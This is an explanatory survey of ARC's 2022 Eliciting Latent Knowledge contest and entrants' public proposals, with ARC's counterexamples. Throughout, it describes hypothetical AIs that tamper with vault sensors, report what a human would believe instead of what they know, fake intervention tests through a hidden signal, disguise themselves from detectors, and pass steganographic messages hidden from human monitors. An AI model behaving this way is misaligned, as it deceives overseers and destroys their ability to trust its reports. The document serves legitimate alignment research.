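# Public writeups by entrants in the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize

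## The ELK problem, the contest and what entrants published

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to answer questions according to what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. It is a research problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was then about a year old and had two researchers. In early 2022 ARC paid prizes for ideas for solving it. ARC received 197 proposals and did not publish them, but it encouraged entrants to post their own. Some did, mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much alignment research first appears.

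### The vault example

The report explains the problem through a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes a given series of actions. People watch the forecast videos and judge which ones look good. A second model learns to imitate those judgements, and a search procedure then picks the actions whose forecast scores best.

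Some actions produce a good-looking video without protecting the diamond. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera. Many of its plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person can judge them only by the video. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. He points out that the AI could help the thief without being fooled, because training rewarded it for a picture of a safe diamond.

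Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, or it could not correctly forecast what the tampered camera will show. ARC's idea is to attach a reporter, a component that learns to answer people's questions by reading that internal state. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get a truthful "no", they could reject the plan even if nobody understood how the trick worked.

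Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. The obvious source is easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, a person can follow everything it does, and people label what happened. Two different kinds of reporter do well on this data. The direct translator, which ARC wants, translates the predictor's latent knowledge into human concepts. The human simulator answers with what a person looking at the same observations would believe.

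To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator goes through those points, finds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and infers everything else as the person would after watching the video.

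The direct translator answers a question *q* with some function *T*(*q*, *s*), where *s* is the predictor's internal state. The human simulator answers with *H*(*q*, *v*, *a*), where *v* is the video and *a* is the actions. In every training example the person understood what happened, so *T*(*q*, *s*) = *H*(*q*, *v*, *a*). Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data give no reason to expect one over the other. Their answers differ only when two different states lead to the same video. The table below adds an ordinary theft to a pair of cases from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). In each case, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

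| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond | Yes | No |

Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If the person mislabels an example, the human simulator reproduces the wrong label and the direct translator does not, so training favors the human simulator.

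### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC works on ELK as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker looks for a counterexample, a conceivable case in which the method yields a dishonest reporter that scores as well as an honest one. The builder may answer that the case is inconsistent, or that training would still produce the honest reporter in that case. If neither answer holds up, the method fails and the builder needs another. Under ARC's worst-case standard, one plausible counterexample is enough to defeat a method, however unlikely the case.

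The breaker must follow rules too. The AI in the counterexample must understand the question, give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and know that the answer is wrong. An AI that correctly forecasts the consequences of a theft while denying the theft meets all three conditions. Cases where a person might be unsure whether the answer was wrong do not count.

The report describes several rounds of the builder-breaker game. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the result using inside knowledge. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth, while the colleagues happen to check three others. A reporter that imitates the colleagues now gets the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred. This reporter matches every label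 but will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

So the builder gives people AI assistants that teach them the missing physics. The breaker replies that an assistant able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor did, because gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, can find useful knowledge without putting it in a form people can follow.

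That reply is convincing only because ARC also requires methods to be competitive, meaning that they must not make the AI much more expensive or less capable than one trained without them. Otherwise, someone else could build the cheaper, unsafe system. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for example, one reader suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in human concepts. Another answered that this might produce a worse predictor, and that a developer who skipped the step would gain an advantage.

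These rounds stem from a difference in ontology, the set of basic concepts a person or an AI uses to represent the world. The most accurate model of the vault might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". A person who fully adopted that model would make excellent predictions but would no longer know how to label the examples.

Christiano and colleagues defend the worst-case standard on two grounds. A method that depends on AI being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after AI becomes able to, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. The standard is also quick to apply, because researchers can reject an idea by working through simplified cases on paper instead of waiting for experiments. However, a method's defeat in this game reveals little about how it would do on an ordinary system, as ARC acknowledged when it announced the contest, writing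 that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

### The contest

ARC's report appeared on LessWrong on 14 December 2021 and the contest opened on 3 January 2022, according to the dates in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) required entrants to specify a training method that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A method could qualify without solving ELK if the breaker would need to add something new to the case to defeat it.

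Clearing that bar earned $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, provided the idea looked promising enough or took a new insight to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples and other contributions that clarified the problem. The bar could rise during the contest, because later entries had to deal with any further counterexamples ARC posted in the comments. ARC also gave retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 to four people with existing proposals: David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit.

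ARC made the standard concrete by listing nine features of a hard case. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or explain why some of them were impossible. In that world, translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complex and take arbitrarily much computation, while simulating a person still takes little. The predictor may be able to predict what a person will believe before it has computed what is true. Tampering may leave no trace that any later action could uncover. Among other things, these assumptions mean that training can't be relied on to favour honesty because honesty is simpler. ARC added that better training data alone would probably not be enough, and that a successful method would likely have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

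Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. He encouraged people to enter anyway for what they would learn, and warned that most would spend more than half their time working out the rules.

ARC first planned to judge entries until the end of January, then set a deadline of 15 February. It announced the first awards on 26 January in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). By then it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, all submitted before 14 January, and it awarded $70,000. Sam Marks received the largest sum, $20,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on ARC's board made him ineligible.

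The full results followed on 9 March. ARC chose 32 of the 197 proposals for prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 for honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals resembled one another more than ARC had expected.

A prize meant that ARC judged an entry to have survived the counterexamples listed so far, not that the method solved ELK. In its results, ARC described a further counterexample for every family of prize-winning proposals, though some of these are firmer than others. For proposals that compress the predictor's state, ARC was not sure that the dishonest reporter it had in mind was computationally feasible. Not winning a prize is even weaker evidence about a proposal's merit. ARC wrote that many interesting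 submissions did not meet the condition, that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### The public record

ARC published summaries of the main families of proposals instead of the entries themselves. The summaries cover about 90% of submissions and are arranged by the counterexample that defeats each family. ARC also listed prize-winning proposals by family. Each of the 29 listings is for a person or a team (Karnofsky has two), and sixteen are in one family, proposals to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. The summaries explain the idea that a family's entries shared, but rarely how any one entry was meant to work.

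The rules allowed entrants to post their entries once the contest was over, or earlier if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already posted a counterexample. In the comments on ARC's first-round announcement, one reader asked where to find the proposals, and Dalrymple looked forward to seeing them published so that people could build on each other's ideas.

Only a few posts are certainly contest entries. Three posts in the index have titles that identify them as submissions. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar's *ELK contest submission* (2022) opens by saying that it won a prize, and in which family. Hoagy Cunningham published *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* (2022) on the day of the results and accepted ARC's classification and its main counterexample. The third, "Vaniver's ELK Submission", followed at the end of March. Even these posts may differ from what ARC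 judged. Cunningham linked the original document and noted that some replies to counterexamples were new.

Other entries are public in less visible forms. In *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, Viteri shared the submission itself as an online document, which is mostly a copy of an earlier one with changes that Mark Xu of ARC had requested by email. An entrant who did not win described a scheme in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that began by deliberately training a human simulator.

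A larger group of posts appeared alongside the contest but can't be identified as entries. Some propose training methods, such as Alex Turner's "ELK Proposal: Thinking Via A Human Imitator" and John Wentworth's "Some Hacky ELK Ideas", both from February 2022. Others argue about the problem itself, including whether a solution would be enough to make AI safe. Several of these writers did enter the contest. Abram Demski and Derek Shiller are both on ARC's list of prize winners and posted essays on ELK in late February, but those essays may not be their winning entries. A few posts, including Karnofsky's, are first-person accounts of trying the contest.

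These posts are a self-selected sample. ARC received 197 proposals, but only three posts have "submission" or "sub" in the title. Other entrants may have had many reasons for not posting, including that a counterexample ARC had already listed quickly defeated their proposal. The index may also miss posts that nobody tagged. ARC's summaries are therefore better evidence than the posts of which ideas were common among entrants.

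## Proposals to add sensors or constrain the reporter

The earliest public proposals came a few days before the contest opened. On 30 December 2021, John Maxwell posted several ideas for catching a tampering AI with extra sensors, some real and some imaginary. The next day, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published counterexamples to these ideas and to similar suggestions by Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad. Maxwell, Kumar and Dalrymple later received three of ARC's four retroactive prizes. Contest entries had to work despite Christiano's counterexamples.

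### A secret second sensor

Maxwell's simplest idea is to add a check to any existing training method. Besides the vault's camera, S1, people install a second sensor, S2, on a closed circuit and keep it out of the AI's model of the vault. If a plan earns a high score by fooling S1, fooling S2 as well would not raise the score, so people who secretly read S2 might notice the theft. Maxwell likened this to the held-out data on which researchers test a trained model. If developers keep checking S2 while they adjust the AI, they lose the benefit of holding it out.

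Maxwell saw that the check could fail if S2 ended up in the AI's model and the AI had learned to score plans by what a person with access to every known sensor would think. Christiano's counterexample builds on this with a human simulator that could predict the readings of all the sensors and answer as a person who had seen them all would. This need not take much more computation than simulating a person with one camera. The AI might detect S2 or guess its position from what people had done before. If it was unsure, it could predict what such a sensor would show and assume that the person sees it.

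A commenter replied that the operators control the AI's data, and that if all of it predates S2's installation, the AI is unlikely to plan around that particular sensor. The commenter also sketched a way to remove the incentive to fool S2 even if the AI can predict it. The operators would train a function *F*(*A*, *S1*, *S2*), where *A* is the AI's actions, to say where the diamond is, using staged cases that it can get right only by relying on S2 rather than the camera. They would then score the AI's plans with *F*(*A*, *S1*, *c*), where *c* is a fixed recording of S2 on an uneventful day, so a plan would gain nothing by fooling S2.

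That removes the incentive, but it probably has a drawback. A function that has learned to rely on S2 over the camera may also disregard footage that plainly shows a theft, because *c* always indicates that nothing has happened.

### Sensors that do not exist

Maxwell also proposed training the AI to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has installed. People would repeatedly place a camera at random, record its position and orientation as six numbers, and train the AI to predict the camera's reading from them. The AI could then predict the view from any position, so a thief would have to fake the view from far more places. Shah had privately suggested much the same idea to Christiano, along with a counterexample. Maxwell then replaced the numbers with a description in ordinary language, so that people could ask about instruments beyond current technology. The extreme case is a "diamond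 presence sensor", which would show the probability that the AI's latent knowledge assigns to the diamond being there. Maxwell wondered whether this only moved the ELK problem somewhere else.

Christiano's main objection was that every training example involves a sensor someone really built. If the AI can work out which sensors exist and is then given a description of one that doesn't, it could treat the description as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly, rather than imagine the missing sensor. Christiano thought this might be the more natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world well, since nothing in training required it to reason about an impossible situation. If people rely only on sensors that do exist, they are back to building many of them and hoping that the AI can't tamper with them all.

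A commenter suggested doctoring the data to teach the intended behaviour. In one example, a robot arm damages a microphone, people replace it with an identical one, and someone walks past. The trainers splice the recordings together as if a single microphone had worked throughout, except for a "tampering active" signal while the arm was damaging it. A model that predicts that tampering will silence the microphone would do worse on this data than one that predicts what an undamaged microphone would hear. In another example, a person shuffles cards, shows the top card to the camera and puts it back face down. The trainers then write in what an imaginary X-ray sensor would have shown.

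The reply, apparently from ARC, was that such training might only teach the AI to predict whatever process people used to write the readings. This seems right. The trainers know the answer in each example because they staged the scene, so an AI that reproduces what they would have written scores as well as one that reports what an ideal sensor would show. The two AIs would give different readings only when the trainers themselves would be fooled.

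### Looking for the decisive observation

Maxwell's last idea was to search for a "pivotal new sensor". Suppose the AI predicts that a person who sees only S1 would label the diamond safe, but would label it stolen after also seeing S3. S3 is then worth looking at. It might be a pair of touch sensors showing that a visitor left heavier by the weight of the diamond. Maxwell noted that a reading might change someone's mind for a bad reason, and suggested keeping to basic sensor types to reduce this risk. The AI could also predict whether the label would change if the person had more time to study the readings or were taught more about the vault.

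Christiano thought this was very similar to the core idea in Kumar's and Dalrymple's proposals and answered them together. In one version, another AI designs an experiment to show that people have misunderstood the situation, such as building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. The experiment will reveal nothing if the first AI has already tampered with the instruments that record it. Disabling its own sensors would also hamper the first AI, but it might have built other tools by then, or it might hide the information it needs in the fine detail of an innocent-looking video.

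The experiment might also do the tampering itself and produce alarming evidence about a vault where nothing was wrong. One remedy is to count a state as suspicious only if a short series of actions makes it look bad, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering afresh. Christiano replied with a case where tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering that lasted 200 steps takes 10 steps to expose, but tampering that lasted 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than the 200 steps needed to tamper with an untouched vault. A heavily corrupted vault can therefore look safer under this test than an untouched one.

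Finally, Christiano considered the hope that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. To fake a camera's picture, the AI must specify the picture, and a small change to that specification might produce an image that is obviously false. People could then reject the original plan because it resembles the visible fraud. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that first computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if the actions don't match. Changing action 34,279, for example, would then disable the AI instead of producing a visible fraud. In a less exotic case, an AI in a chaotic environment may have to use early actions to prepare for later ones, so that any small change to the plan would stop the rest of it from working.

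Christiano claimed only that these failures were possible. He did not try to estimate how likely they were, and he allowed that the hopes behind the proposals might hold in practice. His argument therefore does not show how often an actual AI would find tampering that no sensor could expose.

### A prize recipient's rebuttal

Someone who had just received an award from ARC defended hypothetical sensors in the contest thread. People could have a separate AI write instructions for building a sensor that doesn't exist, then include its construction in the situation that the predictor forecasts, instead of describing the sensor. They could test each design beforehand in many known scenarios. The recipient guessed that the range of possible sensors is large but finite, because sensors differ along a limited number of dimensions, such as wavelength, scale, density and orientation.

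For dangers that show up only in combination, the recipient proposed "impulse sensors", which pair an intervention with a recording of what follows. For example, a bystander walks into the diamond room, and a video records whether hidden machines vaporize them. An AI called the "terrifier" would search for the readings most likely to make people reject a plan. It would explain them in under five pages so that a committee could check whether the alarm was justified.

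Christiano had also imagined an army of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with convincing copies, down to the sound and yolk of a breaking egg. The recipient could not think of a case in which all the machines would become active before any tiny sensor detected them, and asked ARC for a specific example if it had one.

The rebuttal largely answers the worry about sensors that don't exist, because if the forecast includes building the sensor, the predictor no longer has to reason about something it knows to be absent. But the AI in the forecast world can then find the sensor and tamper with it, and Christiano had already pointed out that the tampered reading might be the correct prediction. The recipient replies that some sensor would catch the tampering while it was still under way, but that depends on what machines can hide and what people can recognise. Entrants could argue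 that one of ARC's assumed conditions was impossible, but ARC put the burden of proof on them, and being unable to think of a case doesn't meet that burden. The rebuttal is a better argument for trying such sensors in practice than for their working in ARC's worst case. ARC wrote in its results that it was generally interested in situations where people cannot prevent sensor tampering.

### Training a human simulator on purpose

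Other entrants tried to change what the reporter learns rather than the sensors. One who did not win a prize proposed in the contest thread that developers first train a human simulator deliberately. They would add a component to the AI and penalize that component for truthfully reporting that the diamond is gone whenever people would have believed a lie. The component should then learn to answer as a human simulator does. Next, the developers would train the real reporter, with a penalty for using about as much computation as the deliberate simulator.

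A human simulator could easily escape the penalty by doing pointless extra computation, without changing any of its answers. Under ARC's assumptions, direct translation can take arbitrarily more computation than human simulation, so even the padded simulator could use less than an honest reporter. And if honest reporting took about as much computation as the deliberate simulator did, the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

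A more careful version received an honourable mention. Its author posted a summary under the prize results, describing the aim as "mind-blindness". The developers train a human simulator to predict how people would answer and explain their answers. A detector tries to reconstruct the simulator's internal activity from the reporter's, and training rewards the reporter when the detector fails. The author argued that a reporter can easily keep its knowledge out of its answers, but that it would be harder for it to simulate a person without leaving signs of the simulation in its internal activity.

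ARC's counterexample to all such schemes is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. In its results, ARC argued that any reporter has more complicated versions that give the same answers but are hard to adapt to another task. The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can feasibly tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Simpler obfuscation would defeat the actual entries. If simulating a person takes much less computation than direct translation, the obfuscated simulator also takes less. It could do badly on every test of predicting human behaviour and still give the answers people already believe.

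One reader objected that obfuscation takes an enormous amount of computation. In a 2017 benchmark, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. With another method, obfuscating a circuit that multiplies 2-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. Someone, evidently from ARC, replied that obfuscation should multiply the computation by a constant factor, whereas the breaker can make the gap between simulation and translation as large as they like.

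The reader conceded that this was enough for the contest, but still expected the interpreter to succeed in practice. They reasoned that the parts of a neural network develop so that other parts can read them, so another network should be able to learn to read them too. The person replying agreed that gradient descent can probably learn to use a disguised reporter's internal activity. But the proposals also require that turning a disguised simulator into a plain one be simpler than turning an honest reporter into a human simulator. Otherwise the test can't distinguish honest reporters from disguised simulators. The counterexample is weak as a forecast about ordinary training, since nobody showed that training tends to produce such disguises.

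A penalty for resembling a simulated person would also miss a reporter that reasons in some other way, even one that disguises nothing. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is only one example of a reporter that works out answers for itself instead of reading them from the predictor. Any such reporter may fail on questions harder than those it trained on.

### Changing an answer and rerunning the predictor

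Abram Demski, who published the essay "ELK Thought Dump" on 28 February 2022, was the only prize winner among those who proposed testing the reporter by intervening in the predictor. In the Alignment Research Center's description, a person first questions the reporter about a particular case. The person, or a random procedure, then picks a question *Q* and a different answer *A*. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer *A*, and recomputes everything that depends on what it changed. The reporter then answers a range of other questions, and people judge whether those answers are plausible together.

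Suppose the reporter said that the diamond was on the pedestal, and a change to the predictor's internal state makes it say that the diamond is gone. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should alter the predictor's representation of the diamond itself. Rerunning the predictor then updates whatever depends on the diamond, so that a scale under the pedestal, for example, shows a lower weight. If the reporter is a human simulator, it takes its answer from the predicted video, which the predictor computes late. Altering the video may change the answer about the diamond without changing the scale's reading, and people would notice the mismatch.

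This works best when each answer depends on a fixed set of variables in the predictor, because the procedure can then target those variables. ARC doubts that this holds in general. A predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and where it stores a given fact could depend on which other facts it recorded first.

Without fixed locations, a dishonest reporter can fake the intervention. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "answer as if the diamond had been stolen", and simulates a person who looks at the same observations and answers on that assumption.

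The procedure rewrites the signal because it searches for the smallest change that produces the new answer, and rewriting the signal is a far smaller change than building a realistic state in which the diamond is gone. The later answers are all consistent with one another because the reporter is simulating a person who would make them consistent, so it passes every test of plausibility. In normal use nobody changes the signal, and the reporter again reports what a person watching the video would believe.

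ARC worked out this counterexample in detail only for the case where the smallest change means the one that alters the fewest of the predictor's internal values. It wrote that there were other ways to define an intervention but that it did not think any of them worked, and it gave no detailed counterexample for those. A definition that ruled out changes to the signal would defeat the counterexample, but someone would have to find it without already knowing which parts of the predictor stand for real things.

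### Choosing among finished reporters

All these penalties act during training. In a comment under the prize results, an entrant who signs as Thomas asked about instead training many reporters and then picking out an honest one by inspection. A reply that appears to come from ARC said that ARC would "basically declare victory" if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator. But unless the person thinks of a clever way to tell, they must fall back on one of the existing tests, each of which has a counterexample.

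Another commenter thought that it made little difference in principle whether the test was applied during or after training. Anyone with a precise enough test for honesty could use it as a penalty during training. This would usually be more efficient, because a training process biased towards dishonest reporters might hardly ever produce an honest one to pick. A third commenter saw one advantage in testing only after training, which is that the reporter can't learn from the test's feedback how to deceive it.

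Thomas's own entry tried to avoid the need for a direct test by feeding random inputs to many reporters and grouping the reporters by their answers. The inputs included situations far more complex than the training examples. ARC's report suggested that training produces direct translators less often than human simulators, so Thomas expected the honest reporters to be in the smaller groups or among the outliers. The objection was that human simulators don't form one large group. A human simulator can be altered in exponentially many ways to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and each altered version could be more common than all the direct translators put together, in which case being unusual would be almost no evidence of honesty.

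Requiring the reporters to agree with one another does no better. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that agreement helps only if some reporters are already honest, and that if training favours particular human simulators, those are the most likely to agree. Thomas accepted the objection about the groups and called the approach "an interesting dead end".

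## Proposals to make the AI reason through human concepts

Other entrants proposed making honesty useful to the AI instead of penalizing dishonesty. If an AI can forecast well only by passing its reasoning through human concepts, translating accurately into those concepts should improve its forecasts, and people could then read the translation. The largest group of prize-winning entries used a form of this idea.

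### Rewarding a familiar ontology

The most direct suggestion was to reward the AI for using human concepts. Karnofsky made it in the contest thread, and it appears in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum comments. He proposed adding a term to the training loss that favours a human-compatible ontology. In his deliberately crude example, the AI scores higher the more easily people doing "digital neuroscience" can make sense of its internal workings. An AI with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match no familiar concept. Karnofsky had already sent the idea to ARC, which thought its existing counterexamples covered it, and he posted it to find out why.

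The first reply, apparently from Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of ARC's report, objected that the method was not competitive, because the best forecasting network might be one that nobody can understand. It conceded that the idea might work in practice if the performance loss was small and developers agreed to accept it.

Karnofsky asked why this objection didn't apply to every proposal, since they all push the reporter from a fast, simple human simulator towards a slow, complex translator. Mark Xu answered that it matters which component needs the extra compute. ARC assumes that developers train the predictor just as they would if they didn't care about honesty, and then add the reporter. If training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, an increase of 9%. Forcing the predictor to use human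 concepts could require far more compute, because it might rule out the concepts that make its reasoning efficient. Designs that route the forecast through human concepts also change how the predictor trains, so they face the same difficulty. A design that leaves the predictor alone and only rewards the reporter for helping a separate AI avoids it.

Paul Christiano worried instead that the AI would grow neurons designed to look interesting. The neurons would need to play a real part in the AI's computation, and he knew of no adequate definition of "a real part". He thought the proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, but that its success would then be due mostly to their advances in reading neural networks. To meet ARC's standard, someone would have to show that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs as well and is about as complex.

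In Karnofsky's second suggestion, the AI would build a much smaller model to do the same forecasting and question-answering, and the AI's score would depend on how well the small model did. Nobody would have to inspect the AI. The small model would be less intelligent than its human supervisors, so Karnofsky hoped that imitating their reasoning would be harder for it than translating concepts. He admitted that imitating people might not be that hard for it, and ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered this idea too.

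### Making the forecast depend on the answers

Most entrants in this family tested the reporter by whether its answers helped another AI. The Alignment Research Center explained that they asked for useful answers because rewarding varied ones would not rule out a human simulator. A direct translator distinguishes between vaults that look the same on video, but a human simulator can also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, picking one of the many worlds that fit the video, and describing that world. Its answers would vary without being true, and a second AI with limited computing power would struggle to learn anything from them. In the most common version, the second AI had to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. In others, it had to forecast later observations or carry out a physical task, such as defending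 the sensors.

In their *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar build the test into the forecasting by splitting the model into two parts. The reporter takes in the first half of a video and answers questions about the scene. The other part relies on those answers to forecast the second half. It learns by reinforcement, trying different series of questions and adjusting according to how accurate the resulting forecast is. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep the exchange close to natural language.

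Suppose a faint tremor in the picture means that someone is drilling under the pedestal, but no person watching would realise it. A direct translator can pass the forecasting part the information that a thief is below the floor, which helps it predict the pedestal's fall, while a human simulator leaves the thief out. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the model will do better with a direct translator as long as training includes cases like this, where a good forecast requires superhuman understanding.

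They also described two ways their design could fail. The forecasting part might ask only what the input was and compute the rest itself, so the reporter wouldn't need to understand the scene. Or the reporter might put information that people can't understand into its answers. To prevent these failures, they proposed penalizing long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't resemble human ones.

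Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the penalties could make the AI less competitive, but thought the effect might be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, was enough for good predictions. This seems optimistic for a system that has to forecast video, because the picture also depends on shadows, textures and small movements that a summary would leave out. The more of that detail the answers include, the easier it is to hide something in them.

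### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

ARC's first counterexample to this family of proposals is a simple form of steganography, which is hiding extra information in messages that look ordinary to a human reader. The reporter varies the wording of its answers without changing their meaning. "The diamond is safe" and "The diamond remains secure" mean the same thing to a person, but two AIs could use the choice between them to pass a message.

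The reporter can also send information to the other AI through its answers to questions people can't check. If it chooses its answers freely, it can send 20 bits with 20 yes-or-no questions. Honest answers usually carry less. If the true answer to each question is "no" 95% of the time, independently of the others, an honest answer carries about 0.29 bits on average, and all 20 carry fewer than 6. A reporter that uses its answers as a code can therefore send more than three times as much information as one that answers honestly.

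A commenter asked Krakovna and colleagues how their penalties would prevent this, since steganography didn't seem to have simple solutions. The reply in *ELK contest submission* was that a penalty on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, would discourage needless variation, assuming that hidden messages have higher entropy than true answers. In the example above, the 20-bit code would incur a large penalty. But according to the same reply, such simple measures don't solve the general problem. An entropy penalty limits how much the answers can convey but doesn't make them true, because a reporter could stay within 6 bits and use those bits for whatever helps the forecast most.

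ARC thought that simple steganography would essentially always be possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that steganography would defeat. Prize-winning entries had some defence against it. Many limited the answers to a few options or kept only their meaning. Many also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so a reporter couldn't make each one up separately. For example, if it reports that nobody entered the vault, it can't also report that a thief is standing by the pedestal. Requiring consistency could make it much harder to compute how to hide a message.

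The harder counterexample gets around both defences. The reporter chooses a world that encodes its message from among those a person would think possible after watching the video. It then answers every question as if that world were real, so its answers are consistent and need no odd wording. The Alignment Research Center gave the example of events on the far side of the moon, which the reporter can invent freely because they don't affect anything else. People could avoid irrelevant questions like that, but they can't avoid asking about tampering. When a person suspects that someone has tampered with the camera, the video leaves a great deal open, including whether any tampering took place, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of its code.

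ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. ARC imagined cases where the reporter could, but regarded that as a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to proposals that failed only on this counterexample.

### Notes that survive rewording

Hoagy Cunningham's prize-winning entry proposed that, as the AI simulates what will happen next, it should periodically have to turn its internal state into text, pictures or another medium that people understand. A separate model, the "Synonymizer", then expresses the same content in a different form, and the AI must read the new version and continue the simulation from it. This rewriting would destroy a code that depended on the choice between "safe" and "secure". For early experiments, Cunningham suggested prompting GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite paragraphs without changing their meaning.

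Rewording alone doesn't teach the AI to use words as people do, so Cunningham also proposed training it on many labelled images and described videos. For example, the trainers might attach a written description of later frames to a clip, so that an AI that understood the description would predict those frames better. They would also train the AI to return an empty response to incomprehensible or irrelevant notes, which would partly address the problem of the far side of the moon. Cunningham thought his design was still weak at forcing the AI to use language accurately.

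The Synonymizer can't remove a message that lies in the meaning of the notes, because a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) makes this point and reports a test of paraphrasing on written summaries. In that test, aggressive paraphrasing blurred details such as high expenses in summaries that contained no hidden message, and a model that relied on the summaries became too ready to approve cases it should have rejected.

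To answer ARC's harder counterexample, Cunningham proposed training several AIs separately and swapping their notes. One AI would write a note, and another would read it and continue the simulation. Both would have learned what "the diamond is gone" means, but their private codes would probably differ, because nothing determines which invented detail should stand for which hidden fact. He compared the AIs to two image compressors that store the same picture in different ways. The second AI would understand the note's ordinary meaning but find the rest nonsense, so important information could get through only in the ordinary meaning.

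The weakness, as Cunningham recognised, is that the AIs would eventually converge on a shared code. Training rewards each AI for making good use of the other's notes, which includes learning to read anything hidden in them. Swapping could still make hidden messages less useful for a time. He suspected there was a way to combine two systems and keep only the information that both encoded in the same way, but he had no clear idea how to do it.

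Cunningham also considered facts that human language can't express. The AI might act on such a fact and leave it out of its notes. Penalizing this would make the AI less capable, so he proposed giving it a few "free bits", signals with no fixed meaning that it could attach to a note. He expected the AI to use them for the most important things that it couldn't put into words. Researchers could then focus on interpreting a handful of signals instead of the whole network. Even so, the notes might lose so much detail that the AI performed badly whenever it relied on them. Its behaviour with notes would then be a poor guide to its behaviour without them.

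### Borrowing a simulated person's thinking

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* goes further and has a simulated person do some of the AI's thinking. For simplicity, Turner assumes that developers have a perfect simulation of the person who labels the training data, and that both the AI and the person reason with Bayes nets.

Suppose the AI has 100 steps to forecast the rest of a video. It might run for 40 steps, after which an encoder translates its state into the simulated person's concepts. The person thinks for 20 steps, a decoder translates the result back, and the AI uses the last 40 steps to finish its forecast. To answer a question, the reporter reads the AI's final state after the encoder has translated it into the person's concepts. The developers keep the simulated person fixed and train the other components together, both to forecast the video and to match human answers.

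The main difficulty is getting an honest encoder. If the encoder is honest, the reporter's task is fairly easy. It only has to look up the right part of the simulated person's beliefs, as real people do when they answer a question, rather than interpret an alien predictor. The developers can therefore penalize complicated or slow reporters without penalizing honest ones.

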